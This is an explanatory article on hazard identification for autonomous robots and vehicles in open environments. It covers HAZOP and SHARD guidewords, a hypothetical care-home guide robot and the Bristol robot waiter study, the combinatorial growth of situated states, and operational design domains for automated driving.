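# Hazard identification for autonomous agents in open environments: the combinatorial growth of situations and how analysts cope with it

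## What hazard identification is and why open environments make it harder

Hazard identification is the systematic search for the conditions in which a system could cause harm. Engineers begin it early in a design, before they estimate how likely those conditions are, and use the resulting list in most of the later safety work, from requirements to tests. They have had settled methods for chemical plants, aircraft and railways for decades. These methods suit autonomous robots and vehicles less well, especially in open environments, such as public streets and care home corridors, whose contents nobody can fully list or control in advance.

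Definitions of "hazard" differ, and the difference matters for machines that move. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) defines a hazard as a source of potential harm, which makes a staircase a hazard. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999), a doctoral thesis from the University of York, adopts a British military definition, under which a hazard is a physical situation that can lead to an accident. This suits a mobile robot better, because a staircase does no harm until a robot whose floor sensor cannot detect the drop rolls towards it. A hazard is therefore a condition of the agent (the robot or vehicle) and its surroundings together that can lead to harm.

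Risk assessment comes after hazard identification. Pumfrey describes identification as exploratory work, full of "what if" questions, and risk assessment as examining each hazard already on the list to judge how severe the accident could be and how likely it is. Pumfrey notes that engineers often call risk assessment "hazard analysis", but Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, use the same phrase for identification. An engineer who estimates a probability badly can correct it when data arrive, but a hazard missing from the list never gets a probability. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, point out that any safety target calculated from the list is then wrong.

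*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) shows how heavily later work depends on the list of hazards. Its hypothetical robot works in a pond at a nuclear site, where the possible hazards include propeller splash, a failed robot that nobody can retrieve, a hydrogen explosion at the surface and a collision with the pond or its contents. The paper argues the robot's safety only for collision, which it assumes a preliminary hazard analysis has already identified. The analysis is called preliminary because analysts work from little more than a statement of what the robot should do, though they also need to know where it will operate. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) has engineers establish the ground, free space, obstacles and visibility before they look for hazards, but in an open environment there is no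 natural point at which that inventory is complete.

### How guidewords work

Most established methods guide the search for hazards with guidewords, short prompts that a team applies one after another so that it doesn't have to rely on inspiration. The best-known method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). It originated in the chemical industry and, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, became widely used there after the disaster at Flixborough, an English chemical works where 28 people died.

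A HAZOP team divides a design into parts and writes down each part's design intent, which is what the part should do. It then combines each property of the part, such as flow or temperature, with each guideword. The guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", plus "early", "late", "before" and "after" for timing and order. Each combination names a possible departure from the intent, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the design already handles it. Pumfrey reproduces a textbook example in which a line carries hydrocarbon through a settling tank to a reactor. "No" combined with "flow" means that no hydrocarbon flows, perhaps because a pump has failed. The reactor loses its feed and polymer forms in a heat exchanger, so the team asks for a low-level alarm on the tank. "More" combined with "flow" means that the tank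 overfills, so the team asks for a high-level alarm.

Software has no pressure or temperature, so Pumfrey developed a variant called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Its guidewords come from earlier research on how computer systems fail, with "commission" added, and they describe how a service that one component provides to another can fail. The service may be missing (omission), unwanted (commission), early, or late. Its value may be wrong in a way that a check could detect (coarse) or wrong while looking legitimate (subtle).

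An invented example shows both sets applied to one function. A guide robot walks residents of a care home to the dining room, and each resident rests a hand on it while walking. The robot must send its wheels a speed that matches the resident's pace.

| SHARD guideword | What goes wrong with the speed command | Nearest HAZOP guideword | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No command reaches the wheels | No | The robot stops and the resident walks into it |
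| Commission | A command arrives while the robot should stand still | As well as | The robot moves off as the resident leans on it |
| Early | The command arrives before the resident is ready | Early, before | The resident lunges after the robot |
| Late | The robot slows only after the resident has slowed | Late, after | The robot pulls the resident forward |
| Coarse | The speed is far beyond anything the robot should do | More | A range check stops the robot, or it bolts |
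| Subtle | The speed is permissible but a little too high | More | The resident hurries and loses balance |

HAZOP's guideword "reverse" has no SHARD counterpart in the table. Analysts in a SHARD session would classify a robot backing into the person behind it as a coarse or a subtle error, depending on whether reversing is ever a permissible command. Because of small gaps like this, analysts have to gain confidence in a set of guidewords by using it. Pumfrey says the chemical industry's set was refined over some thirty years, and doubt about applying that set to software led to a new one.

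The last column has a different weakness. Every entry assumes a clear, level corridor with one resident and nobody else. If the corridor has a flight of stairs or a second resident with a walking frame, the analyst has to rewrite the column.

### The robot waiter study

Dogramadzi and colleagues encountered this problem at Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011. They were contributing to ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots that includes a list of common hazards, and they wanted to see whether analysing a plausible robot would reveal hazards to add to it. They chose a hypothetical robot waiter that would take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and bring it to the customer.

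The team first broke this job into a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks, allowing for a few problems, such as a drink running out or a customer leaving. Using a NASA agent architecture as a template, they worked out which internal processes the robot would need for each task. They also recorded their assumptions that the floor would be flat and on a single storey, that drinks would stand at known places on the bar in lidded cups or plastic bottles, and that the robot would carry one drink at a time and wait for customers to call it. They had in mind places ranging from a laboratory lounge to a restaurant and a private home. In six sessions between April and June 2011, the same people then applied the SHARD guidewords to only part of this model, because the work is slow.

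The worksheets look much like those for any other machine. Under "Pick Up Drink", if the arm fails to move, service is lost but safety is unaffected. If the arm drives into the table, it may damage itself and cause trouble later, so the team called for proximity sensors on it. Even so, the severity of one failure depended on the café. When the arm knocks over other drinks, the entry assumes that the bar has drains or that the spill will not reach the floor.

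The discussion kept drifting from the guidewords to where the robot was and what was around it, because the team couldn't judge how bad a failure would be without knowing that. Their example is a robot that crosses a room too fast because of a control error or a motor fault. If it hits a chair, the chair falls over, but if it hits a child, the injury may be serious enough that the designers must build in protection against it. Both cases begin with the same failure, and a team working through the guidewords would reach both from the same prompt.

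Aircraft engineers face this dependence too. In a related method, functional hazard assessment, they judge the consequences of each failure separately for each phase of flight, such as take-off, cruise and landing. This works because the phases are few and well known. A café has no comparable list, and the SHARD guidewords did not help the team to make one. The team used them to identify a comprehensive range of internal errors, but the only features of the environment anyone mentioned were those already in the task model.

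This evidence is fairly thin. The team analysed its own design, left the analysis unfinished, and reported an impression of how the discussion went, with no second team for comparison and no count of missed hazards. Other work supports the same conclusion, though. When Dogramadzi and colleagues reviewed published analyses of a robot that helps people stand and walk and of a therapeutic robot for disabled children, they found that neither included hazards from things unconnected with the robot's task. Two decades earlier, Seward, Bradley and Margrave (1994) had described shortfalls in HAZOP and two other standard techniques in *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots*. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, agrees that engineers must extend or adapt the established methods for robots in unstructured environments. Guiochet's more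 conservative remedy keeps HAZOP and couples it with a formal description of the robot's tasks and its interactions with people. Robot manufacturers now use this method.

In its HAZOP standard, the IEC tells teams to consider foreseeable abnormal conditions in the surroundings, including extreme weather and interference by third parties. It also warns that the value of a study depends on the design description, and that most written design intents cover only basic functions in normal operation. The gaps in these descriptions seem to be the main problem, because a team won't apply guidewords such as "more" or "late" to a guide dog that the description leaves out. Dogramadzi and colleagues worried that a set of guidewords could lead a manufacturer to believe that an incomplete assessment was complete.

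### Mission and non-mission interactions

The Bristol team concluded that the task model had left out most of what a robot has to do. A robot's mission tasks are the ones it must perform to do its job. Its non-mission tasks are whatever else it must do to operate in its environment without causing an accident, such as steering around something unrelated to its job. A feature is anything in the environment that can affect the agent or that the agent can affect, and a non-mission interaction is an encounter with a feature that is not part of the assigned task. For the café, Harper and Caleb-Solly give the examples of a hole in the floor, a child who is not ordering anything, and a guide dog. For the invented guide robot, the resident and the dining-room door are part of the mission, while a cleaner's cable across the corridor and a visiting grandchild who wants a ride are non-mission features.

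Dogramadzi and colleagues thought that non-mission tasks might well make up the great majority of a robot's behaviour. They gave no count, and any count would depend on how finely an analyst divides up the encounters. Their general point is still plausible, since a waiter's duties fit on a page, but human waiters also handle many other situations without written instructions.

The team used this idea to separate automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system performs its mission without human help but has no provision for anything else, so people must either prepare the environment to prevent non-mission interactions or supervise the system. Factory machines and driverless railways work this way. An autonomous system, such as a robot waiter or a planetary rover, operates unsupervised in a place that nobody has prepared for it. The distinction has little to do with how sophisticated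 the software is, so the same delivery trolley could be automatic in a fenced warehouse aisle and autonomous in a hospital lobby. The more non-mission interactions a system must handle alone, the more autonomous it is.

Harper and Caleb-Solly observe that ordinary design practice often overlooks non-mission interactions, and that supervision or a constrained environment usually compensates for this. An autonomous agent in an open environment has neither safeguard. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazards*, guidance from the University of York, accepts structured brainstorms and checklists in many cases, particularly where a robot takes over well-understood human tasks in a closed environment, but says that open environments need more guidance. Analysts of these systems must identify the non-mission interactions before they can begin the usual study of internal failures. Dogramadzi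 and colleagues proposed Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA) for this step, which they expected to become the dominant part of the work.

### Situated states

The size of that job depends on what the analyst counts. Harper and Caleb-Solly attribute the difficulty of unbounded environments to a "combinatorial expansion in the number of situated states". They do not formally define the term, but a situated state can be taken here to mean one combination of the agent's task, its internal condition and the features around it. The guide robot is in one situated state when it has a worn brake and is escorting a resident towards a chair on a dry floor. If a child were there instead of the chair, the robot would be in a different state.

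In these terms, the waiter team could vary the task by moving through the hierarchy, and the internal condition by applying guidewords. It had no procedure for varying the surroundings, so the chair and the child came up only because someone happened to think of them.

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes hazards more mathematically. In its model, the robot is always in some state S, which belongs to the set W of all possible states of the world, and the hazardous states form a subset H of W. Nobody knows all of W or H, and whenever a loss occurs, the states that led to it should be added to H. Situated states are coarser than the members of W. A child two metres ahead and a child slightly further off are different states of the world, but an analyst would normally treat both as one situated state. The analyst needs this grouping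 to have a finite list to examine, but must then assume that the differences within each group do not matter to safety.

### The demand for all reasonably foreseeable hazards

Manufacturers do not have to find every hazard, and nobody could prove that they had found them all. Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that a system's working life and environment have no fixed bounds, so conventional methods aim to cover every logical type of hazard and rely on engineers' knowledge and intuition to identify particular instances. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy also holds that developers cannot prove that hazard identification is complete and must instead demonstrate sufficient confidence that it is.

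Makers are usually required to identify all *reasonably foreseeable* hazards, and Dogramadzi and colleagues expected that robot manufacturers would have to demonstrate objectively that they had done so for any product they sell. Under UK law, a manufacturer or employer has, in outline, three defences after an accident: that the harm was not foreseeable, that further precautions were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside the scope of the undertaking. "Objectively" means that a court makes no allowance for the personal qualities of the people who did the analysis. Harper and Caleb-Solly, who base their case for ESHA on the duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), use a competent safety engineer as the standard. They count a hazard as foreseeable if such an engineer could plausibly have identified it, however hard the actual team worked.

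Makers also have a commercial reason to identify hazards, since an overlooked one exposes them to liability. In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the existing rules on 20 January 2027. The trade outlet Motion and Mechatronics quotes a supplier of safety equipment who calls identifying hazards and documenting the results essential for mobile robots. The supplier has a commercial interest in this view, but makers have a duty to identify hazards regardless.

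Two of the UK defences, unforeseeability and scope, are especially hard to use in open environments. A guide dog in a café is easy to foresee, even if it is missing from the worksheet. Harper and Caleb-Solly warn that where the environment is unconstrained, a developer may be unable to show that any potential cause of harm is out of scope. A company that sells its guide robot simply "for care homes", for example, would have trouble arguing that a visiting grandchild was out of scope.

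## How the number of situated states grows

A company that sells a guide robot "for care homes" has to reckon with every situated state that a care home can produce, and counting those states takes little more than multiplication. The analyst lists the factors that can vary, such as the floor surface or the light, and divides each one into a few distinct values. If every value of each factor can occur alongside every value of the others, the number of states is

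N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

where k is the number of factors and v₁ to vₖ are the numbers of values they can take. Three floor surfaces and four floor conditions make 12 combinations. Adding three kinds of light lengthens the list of values from seven to ten but raises the number of combinations from 12 to 36.

### The guide robot's eight factors

The factors for the invented guide robot are adapted from a 2012 study of the same kind of care-home robot by a master's student at Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Dogramadzi and colleagues published the student's list of features such a robot might meet. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

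| Factor | Values | Number of values | States so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Bedroom, bathroom, living room, common room, kitchen, storeroom, corridor, lift, staircase | 9 | 9 |
| Floor surface | Carpet, polished tile, varnished wood | 3 | 27 |
| Floor condition | Clear and dry, wet, slippery with detergent, cluttered | 4 | 108 |
| Light | Daylight, artificial light, darkness | 3 | 324 |
| Resident's condition | Steady, unsteady, distracted | 3 | 972 |
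| Other agent nearby | None, another resident, care worker, child, pet, another robot | 6 | 5,832 |
| Robot's task | Waiting for a call, asking for the destination, escorting, finishing the journey | 4 | 23,328 |
| Robot fault | None, worn brake, failed floor sensor | 3 | 69,984 |

The 35 values in the table combine into 69,984 states. A team that spent five minutes on each would need 5,832 hours, or almost three years of forty-hour weeks. Five minutes is optimistic, because the team has to picture the situation, work out what could go wrong and agree on how bad it would be. The student, who took features one at a time, made worksheets for only some of the list.

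Late discoveries add a lot of work for the same reason. If someone points out that the corridor lights sometimes flicker, adding that one value to the table creates 23,328 more states, because flickering light can occur with every combination of the other factors. Dividing a factor more finely also multiplies the states. The student's entry for the robot's user covers eight traits, including eyesight, balance and native language. Even with only two values each, these traits would make 256 combinations, compared with three in the table.

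Dogramadzi and colleagues expected non-mission interactions to multiply rapidly as designers gave robots more tasks and more places to work. They thought people could still identify hazards by hand for relatively simple robots, which do a few things in predictable surroundings. For more sophisticated robots, they judged that this work would become "prohibitively expensive" and that designers could no longer credibly claim to have taken all reasonably foreseeable steps.

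### Features that come and go

Many features are either present or absent. Each one doubles the number of states, because every existing state can occur with or without it, so n such features have 2ⁿ combinations. If the team adds ten of them to the guide robot's table, such as a trailing cable, an open door or a toy on the floor, the number of states is multiplied by 1,024, to about 72 million. At five minutes each, these would take about 2,900 years of forty-hour weeks.

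The student's list goes well beyond ten, with 32 kinds of obstacle and simple object, from doorsteps and potted plants to waste bins and things falling off tables. Their presence or absence alone gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. That figure leaves out where each object is, which matters a good deal to a robot trying to get past it.

### Groups and sequences

The table allows only one other agent near the robot at a time, which is unrealistic for a care home at lunchtime. If up to three agents of the same five kinds can be present, there are 56 possible groups, including the empty one. In general, up to m agents of k kinds can form (k + m)! ÷ (k! × m!) groups, where ! means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). Replacing the table's six values with these 56 groups raises the total to 653,184. If it also matters who is nearest to the robot and who is next, the 56 groups become 156 arrangements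 and the total passes 1.8 million.

Events can also happen in different orders, which adds more situations. Three people can cross the robot's path in six orders, and five people in 120. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) gives a rural-road example in which the possibilities increase factorially with two numbers, n and m. Even when n is 3 and m is 2, writing out all the possibilities as a finite set of parameters is practically impossible. The paper's alternative is a declarative description, which states the conditions a situation must satisfy and leaves the combinations implicit. This description is much shorter, but the vehicle can still meet every situation it covers.

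Some hazards appear only when an analyst considers a sequence of states. For example, the guide robot might cross a wet bathroom and then enter a corridor with a dry, polished floor. The corridor looks harmless on its own, but the robot's wheels are still wet, so it may slide when it brakes. If any state can follow any other, a list of N states gives Nᵏ sequences of length k. The guide robot has 69,984 states, which gives 69,984³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁴, sequences of three states.

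That figure is too high, because a robot cannot jump from the kitchen to a bedroom at the same instant as the floor changes and a cat takes the place of a child. Letting at most one factor change at each step gives a figure that is too low, because a robot that goes through a doorway may change area, floor surface and light at once. Under that rule, the robot can stay as it is or make one of 27 changes from any state, which gives about 55 million sequences of three states. The realistic number lies between the two figures, and even the lower one is nearly 800 times the number of single states.

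### Counts from automated driving

Researchers in automated driving have made similar calculations for real systems. They usually start by describing a scenario in words, such as a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated one. They then turn it into a logical scenario, a set of parameters with ranges, such as the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. Choosing one value for every parameter produces a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, conclude that there are too many parameters to test every combination.

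The figures are very large even for ordinary manoeuvres. *Which Scenarios Need to be Tested to Ensure Automated Driving Safety*, a set of slides by Weber, Frerichs and Eberle from the carmaker Opel, cites the same two researchers for a count of about 8 × 10²³ cases for the cut-in alone. A computer that simulated a million of these cases every second would need about 25 billion years. In their own analysis of a cut-in, Weber and colleagues list 22 parameters that might influence the outcome. An average of about twelve values per parameter would produce a number of this size.

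The analyst largely chooses how many values a parameter has, because most of these quantities are continuous. For example, low sun can blind a camera, so a tester may want to vary the sun's position. In steps of ten degrees, 36 compass directions and nine heights above the horizon give 324 positions. In steps of one degree, there are 32,400. Halving the step size for all 22 parameters of the cut-in would multiply the number of cases by 2²², or about four million. *Functional Decomposition Approach* (Amersbach, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, found that the testing effort depends strongly on step size, and left the choice of steps for continuous parameters to further research.

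*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) reports a count of 10³¹ test cases for an illustrative set of nine driving scenarios, and notes that Amersbach chose both the parameters and the number of values for each. It also cites a count of 1.8 × 10³⁷ for a system that assists with overtaking, and advises caution with all such numbers because they rest on so many assumptions. A different number of values per parameter could easily reverse the order of the two counts, so they can't be used to judge how much harder overtaking is to make safe than the nine scenarios together. Still, exhaustive testing is out of reach under any reasonable choice of parameters and values. Amersbach reduced the number of cases by up to a hundredfold by testing parts of the driving function separately, but that would still leave at least 10²⁹ of the 10³¹.

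### Long lists and incomplete lists

These counts assume that analysts have already listed the factors. The resulting list of situations may be far too long to work through, but it is finite, and a team can say how much of it remains. Faster computers, sampling and well-chosen tests all help with that length. In an open environment, the list of factors is also incomplete, and more computing power doesn't fix this because a program that combines the listed factors can't produce one that nobody listed.

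Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that one can always find new types of scenario in the real world, as well as new instances of known types. New instances only lengthen the list of scenarios, but a new type, such as the first electric scooter a car meets on a road designed for cars and bicycles, shows that the list was incomplete.

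The guide robot's table has gaps of this kind. The student brainstormed the original list without visiting a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that it would not be complete enough for a commercial product. The list includes guide dogs, spilt marbles and salty sea air, but omits ramps and oxygen tubing trailing behind a resident. A visit to one care home would probably reveal both, but not what the next home contains or what a visitor will bring in next year.

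An omission like this affects far more than one row. Suppose the team examines all 69,984 states but has overlooked ten yes/no features. There are then about 72 million states, and the team has covered only one in 1,024, those in which none of the ten features is present. It would still record the analysis as finished. The team may have missed a much smaller share of the risk than of the states, since the overlooked features may rarely occur. But it can't estimate that share from its own table, because it doesn't know which features it overlooked or how many.

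The two problems can also occur together. Harper and Caleb-Solly give the example of all the roads one could build from junctions, bends and straight sections. An analyst might list every kind of piece and still never finish listing the roads, because pieces can repeat and a road has no maximum length. Harper and Caleb-Solly concede that complexity and combinations may limit how practical their own survey method is. They hope that a carefully structured list will at least show where it is incomplete, so that engineers can allow for the gaps when writing safety requirements.

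### Why pruning is circular

Some ways of shortening a long list of states are sound, such as removing combinations that cannot occur. If a survey of the building shows that each area has only one floor surface, the area determines the surface, and the guide robot's 69,984 states fall to 23,328. This reduction is valid only until the surfaces change, for example when someone puts down a rug.

Removing a factor because it seems irrelevant to safety is harder to justify. Light, for example, is irrelevant only if changing it never changes whether a state is hazardous, whatever the values of the other seven factors. Removing it would cut the number of states by two-thirds, from 69,984 to 23,328. But to check case by case that it is irrelevant, the team would have to compare all three kinds of light in each of the 23,328 combinations of the other factors, which means examining all 69,984 states.

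In practice, teams avoid examining every state by arguing in general terms. They might reason that the robot navigates with a laser scanner, which supplies its own light, so darkness cannot affect the robot. Such an argument deals with thousands of states at once, and hazard analysis would be impossible without arguments of this kind. But it covers only the ways of causing harm that the team has thought of. The scanner may work in the dark, but the resident may slip on a wet patch they can't see and pull the robot over. To notice this hazard, someone has to consider darkness, a wet floor and a person together, which is the kind of combination the team hoped to leave out.

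The same circularity affects the choice of parameters for driving tests. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines UN Regulation 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping, which cover cut-ins, cut-outs (where the car ahead leaves the lane) and braking by the car ahead. The regulation does not explain how its parameters were chosen, and the paper finds that many research studies don't explain their choices either. The effort of calculating reliable statistics grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so researchers have good reason to use few. One group has proposed a metric for deciding how many to keep, but the paper objects that it ignores how much the simulation results change when a parameter is removed. To measure that change, researchers would first have to run simulations that include the parameter.

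Pruning also does not fix incomplete lists, because a team can only remove features it has thought of. If a finished worksheet has no row for darkness, a later assessor cannot tell whether the team rejected darkness or never considered it, unless the team recorded what it removed and why.

### The objection that most combinations don't matter

Nobody proposes to examine all 10³¹ cases, because most combinations are harmless and most of the rest are nearly identical. For example, a robot waiting in a storeroom in daylight is no more dangerous if the floor is wood instead of tile. Amersbach and Winner also worked with a much smaller target than the full set of combinations. They estimated how many scenarios would correspond to the distance that a conventional road test would have to cover, and found that this was only about ten times the number that developers could feasibly simulate.

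The objection is right about the workload. The number of states measures the size of the space to be searched, and a team that planned to examine every state would waste most of its time. But a team that knows most states are harmless still doesn't know which ones are hazardous. Amersbach and Winner list the lack of representative scenario catalogues among the remaining problems, so a team with a target number of scenarios must still decide which ones to run.

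The difficulty is greatest when a hazard depends on several conditions at once. Suppose the guide robot has a worn brake and is escorting an unsteady resident across a wet floor when a child runs in front of it. The robot brakes late and slides, and the resident, who was leaning on it, falls. Suppose also that the resident would stay upright if any one of these five conditions were missing. All five occur together in 81 of the robot's 69,984 states, or one in 864.

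A team that starts from a normal situation and varies one factor at a time has only 28 states to examine and can finish in two hours and twenty minutes. It will examine the wet floor, the worn brake and the child separately and find nothing serious. Random sampling does a little better, but a team that examined 500 random states, about a week's work, would still have a 56 per cent chance of missing all 81.

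The objection may well be right that those 81 states are equivalent, since they differ only in area, floor surface and light. If so, the team would need to find just one of them. But to group them in advance, it would have to know that these three factors make no difference to this hazard and that the other five do. Equivalence is therefore much less help in finding a hazard than in grouping states once the hazard is known.

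Treating neighbouring cases as equivalent can also fail. A tester who divides every parameter into regular steps and simulates only the resulting grid assumes that nothing important happens between the grid points. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites research in which this approach overlooked scenarios more critical than any it simulated. The guide robot's table could miss hazards in the same way, because "daylight" covers both an overcast noon and a low winter sun reflecting off polished tiles, and only the second is likely to dazzle a camera.

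Whether a coincidence of five conditions is too rare to worry about depends on how many robots are in service. If it occurs once in 100,000 journeys, a single robot making 20 journeys a day will meet it about once in 14 years, and an affordable trial would almost certainly miss it. A fleet of 500 such robots would meet it about every ten days.

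## Setting the limits of the operating environment

Before analysis begins, a company can shorten the list of situated states by restricting where and when its product may work. For example, it might sell the guide robot only to care homes with tiled floors and keep it out of the kitchen. The remaining conditions, in which the product is designed to operate, are its operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving.

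Most limits on the operating environment reflect something the machine does badly. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance on road vehicles, traces them to problems with sensing, such as low sun dazzling a camera, and with action, such as ice lengthening a car's stopping distance. Developers must show that the vehicle is safe within its limits, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state. Narrower limits make it easier to show that the vehicle is safe within them, but the vehicle will probably reach them more often.

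### How engineers write a domain

An ODD description lists attributes of the environment and says which values of each are acceptable. ISO (2023), the international standards body, supplies a list of attributes for automated vehicles in its standard 34503, sorted into three groups:

- Scenery elements are the parts of the surroundings that stay in place, such as lanes, road surfaces, junctions and temporary road structures. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery too.
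- Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each statement in the description includes a value, excludes it or permits it on a condition, such as allowing rain only when the agent is moving below a certain speed. ISO calls for objective boundaries, so a rainfall rate is better than "light rain". The writer must also decide whether values that no statement mentions are included, as in a permissive description, or excluded, as in a restrictive one.

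Operating conditions multiply in the same way as the guide robot's states. *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives an example with three road types, each with or without pedestrians, which makes six combinations. A system designed only for motorways without pedestrians has one of the six as its operational design domain. A companion paper, *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024), adds a speed limit of 60 km/h. Three short statements still specify this domain, but it now contains infinitely many combinations because speed is continuous, so even a short description can leave a great deal to analyse.

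The statements rest on assumptions that other people have to keep true. The Bristol team's notes on its robot waiter described a small domain almost entirely through assumptions, such as a flat floor and lidded cups.

### The domain designed for and the domain that exists

An ODD describes the conditions a machine is designed for, which may differ from those in the place where it works. ISO therefore calls that place the target operational domain, and the conditions around the vehicle at any moment the current operational domain. A shuttle designed for dry weather may serve a town where it often rains, and the mismatch will not be apparent on a dry morning.

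ISO is not quite consistent about how a system's operational design domain (ODD) should relate to the place where the system works. It says that the place will often include conditions outside the ODD, but also that one can expect the ODD to cover the whole place. The second statement makes more sense as a requirement, and ISO also offers that reading. If a system does not meet the requirement, the developer needs other measures to reduce the risk.

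Shakeri objects that ISO's "ODD taxonomy" is really a taxonomy of the operational domain, since an operational design domain (ODD) belongs to one particular system and changes with its sensors. The distinction matters because analysts who list only the conditions their design can handle learn little about the place where it will operate. The waiter team's task model had the same weakness.

A standard list of attributes helps with this problem but does not solve it. ASAM, an industry association that has worked on a machine-readable format for operational design domains (ODDs), accepts that no such list can be exhaustive. An ODD description can be complete only relative to the list, meaning that it gives every listed attribute a definite boundary.

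### The guide robot's restricted domain

Suppose the company restricts three of the guide robot's eight factors, as follows.

| Factor | Permitted | Excluded | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Bedroom, living room, common room, corridor, lift | Bathroom, kitchen, storeroom, staircase | The robot's map is correct and staff keep doors shut |
| Floor surface | Polished tile | Carpet, varnished wood | Nobody puts down a rug |
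| Other agent nearby | None, another resident, care worker, child, another robot | Pet | Visitors leave animals at home |

The areas fall from nine to five, the surfaces from three to one and the values for other agents from six to five. The other five factors keep all their values, so the total is

5 × 1 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 10,800

states instead of 69,984. At five minutes each, the team would need 900 hours, or about five months of forty-hour weeks, instead of almost three years. That is a large saving for three lines of text.

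The restriction divides the total by 6.48, but each added yes/no feature still doubles it. Three such features, say a trailing cable, an open door and a toy on the floor, raise the 10,800 states to 86,400, more than the team started with, and ten raise them to about 11 million.

A smaller domain does not necessarily contain fewer serious hazards. The accident that required a worn brake, an unsteady resident, a wet floor, a child and an escorting robot is still possible, because the company excluded none of those conditions. They now occur together in 15 of 10,800 states, or one in 720, compared with one in 864 before the domain was reduced.

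### Why a geographic fence is not enough

Developers of automated vehicles often limit them to a mapped area, a practice known as geofencing. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) drew on their experience with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects to list, under four headings, what else can vary. When announcing the paper, Koopman remarked that making validation tractable takes far more than a geofence.

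| Heading | What the list covers | Some of the less obvious entries |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Terrain, weather, infrastructure, traffic law and custom, regional differences, communications, age of map data, which rare conditions are in scope | Lanes that change direction with the time of day; temporary rules for a hurricane evacuation |
| Objects and events | Obstacles, people, vehicles and animals, and how they move | Funeral processions; a bouncing drink can; something that fails to move when it should |
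| Manoeuvres | Turns, lane changes and parking, plus every mode outside normal driving | Car washes; the safety of emergency crews after a crash |
| Fault management | Limits of the equipment, faults, and responses to both | Smashed insects on a sensor; a half-filled tanker; biased training data |

A geofence fixes some of these conditions, mainly the road layout, the signs and the local law, but rain, roadworks, funeral processions and bald tyres all occur inside it. Koopman and Fratrik argue that developers must either ensure that the vehicle handles every combination across the four headings or declare the combination outside the intended operation. They warn against dismissing any combination as unlikely when the fleet is large.

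The paper has no data on how often each factor causes harm, and it acknowledges that its lists are probably incomplete, that its four headings overlap, and that many vehicles with a limited operational design domain (ODD) will not encounter much of the list. Its main argument still holds because it depends only on many factors varying within any ODD. The paper leaves the analysis of combinations as an essential next step, and warns that some combinations may be dangerous even after developers have dealt with every factor separately.

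Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with California regulators, shows how little a capable system may exclude. The robotaxi company's domain covers every type of road it can use for rides and deliveries, from freeways to driveways, at all speed limits, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. Apart from the map boundary, the main exclusion is driverless operation when widespread snow or ice has accumulated on the road. Almost everything on Koopman and Fratrik's lists can occur inside this domain, so the limits do little to reduce the analysis.

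Even the one weather limit is hard to draw. The filing gives no depth or area at which snow becomes "widespread", and Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) calls snow a spectrum of conditions. The threshold matters more now that Waymo carries passengers in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the company did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. In the European Union, such limits are part of the ODD that the authorities approve.

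### How much detail to include

York's guidance for all kinds of autonomous systems uses a similar description, the operational domain model. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the first stage, developers define what the system will do by itself, the domain where it will do so, and the scenarios it may meet there. They must consider interactions outside the system's assigned task as well as the task itself, and check that the domain has the right scope and level of detail.

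Too little detail in the description of the operating environment hides hazards, and too much produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. For an office robot, the category "wall" is too coarse because some sensors can't detect translucent walls. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the category "people" may hide differences between children and adults that affect safety.

Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, propose describing the operating environment in very little detail at first. An analyst who lists every conceivable object with its size, colour and texture soon faces what they call a "state explosion", and most of the entries will be irrelevant to safety. Their first description of an office therefore contains only broad classes, such as moving objects and furniture. The team then repeats a cycle of design,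 description, safety analysis and safety requirements, adding detail only when the analysis shows it is needed.

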